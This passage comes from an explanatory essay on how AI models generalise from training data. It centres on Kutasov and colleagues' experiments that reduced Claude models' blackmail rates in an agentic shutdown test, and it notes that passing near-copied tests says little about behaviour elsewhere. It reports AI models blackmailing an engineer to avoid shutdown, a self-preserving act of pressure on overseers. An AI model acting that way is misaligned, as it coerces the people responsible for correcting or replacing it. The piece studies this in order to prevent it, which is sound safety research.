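| Near-copies, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind, but more of it | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The introduction says that the advice data reduced misbehaviour to zero, but the later results imply about 1%.

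Near-copies with and without reasoning showed the same good behaviour in similar situations, so the difference between 15% and 3% must come from what else the replies contained. One explanation is that an action alone fits too many rules. A model that declines to blackmail an engineer might be following "don't harm people to get what you want" or merely "ignore compromising emails". A stated reason favours the first rule, much as a description of a program can rule out alternatives that an example allows. The replies with reasoning may also have been better in other ways. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the final step in making the advice data, which rewrote each answer to match the constitution more closely, misbehaviour was 19%, so the quality of the explanations mattered and the advice didn't work simply because it was about ethics.

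The more important comparison is on situations unlike the test, for which Kutasov and colleagues used a separate automated audit that checks for many kinds of misconduct. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, says that training on near-copies did not improve results on this audit. The model trained on the advice data did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour, even though those data looked much less like the original test.

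Anthropic's released models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on near-copies of the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. In situations very unlike the test, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on near-copies. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. For a model that trained on near-copies, such a score is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, just as passing the original three tests was weak evidence of how ChatGPT's program handled the number 8.

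### Falling back on the prior

Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail arose because most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools to act with. These data fitted both "behave well in every situation" and "behave well in conversations". They suggest that when the model had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned in *pretraining*, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. It treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do.

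Some of their results support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude, as if the good behaviour were partly tied to the Claude character. In another experiment, the researchers changed the model's expectations directly by training it on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well. With a large set of such documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

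The improvement from documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning in a Haiku-class model, similar to how first goals persisted in Brown and Young's mazes. More varied examples helped too. When the researchers added tool descriptions to training conversations, behaviour on the test improved slightly faster, although the model never needed the tools.

Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests and the audit cover a limited number of situations, so they can't rule out serious misconduct in others. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning bad habits in training environments that reward them.

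### How training differs from programming by example

A synthesizer with a small language can search systematically for rival programs, but nobody can do this for the rules a large network might learn. Langosco and colleagues checked the goal "go to the wall" because they had thought of it, and they acknowledge that other goals could also explain what their agents did. Brown and Young's results are more encouraging, but the objects they used differed only in colour and shape. Richter and Papadakis found that collecting several answers from a model may not reveal the alternatives either.

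Training data also differ from a teacher's examples because people mostly don't choose them to rule anything out. Claude's safety conversations contained no tool use, for example, but nobody left it out to show that Claude's good behaviour applies only to conversations, so a learner shouldn't draw that conclusion. Developers can reduce this difference by choosing some of the data more deliberately, and the experiments suggest that a small amount can have a large effect. Two per cent of levels changed what the CoinRun agent did, and 3 million tokens of advice achieved as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies.

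Inputs that nobody foresees are harder to deal with. An Excel user's column is finite, so she could in principle check every row. The developers who tested only text passwords knew their software well but still missed a case that 25 patches got wrong. A model that acts on its own will meet far stranger situations, which the guarantee for random examples doesn't cover. An adversary can search for situations where the model fails, but only among the levels it can create.

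However, pretraining gives a language model a prior that often resembles human expectations, and the CoinRun agent had no such prior. It had learned only from its training levels, where a coin was just a shape that always appeared beside a wall. A person who had played other video games would probably have gone for the coin.

The coding results support this argument more than their headline figures suggest. Infinitely many wrong patches would pass the original tests of SWE-bench Verified, yet about four in five of the accepted patches also passed Yu and colleagues' stricter tests. The original tests alone can't explain that. The agents also had the problem reports, and they needed a good sense of what developers who write such reports usually want. The advice data support a similar conclusion, because a model could hardly apply advice for users to its own actions unless it already connected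 the two.

But a prior can match what people expect without matching what they want. Anyone who has read much science fiction might predict that an AI facing shutdown will blackmail someone, and a model that learned from the same stories may predict it too. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, the blackmail came from the prior, in a situation that the safety examples didn't cover. The same prior that helps a model guess what "Mr Feynman" is an example of can then lead it to the wrong answer. Their experiment with documents and stories shows that developers can improve the prior without an example of the situation they are worried about, although the model still chose blackmail 19% of the time.
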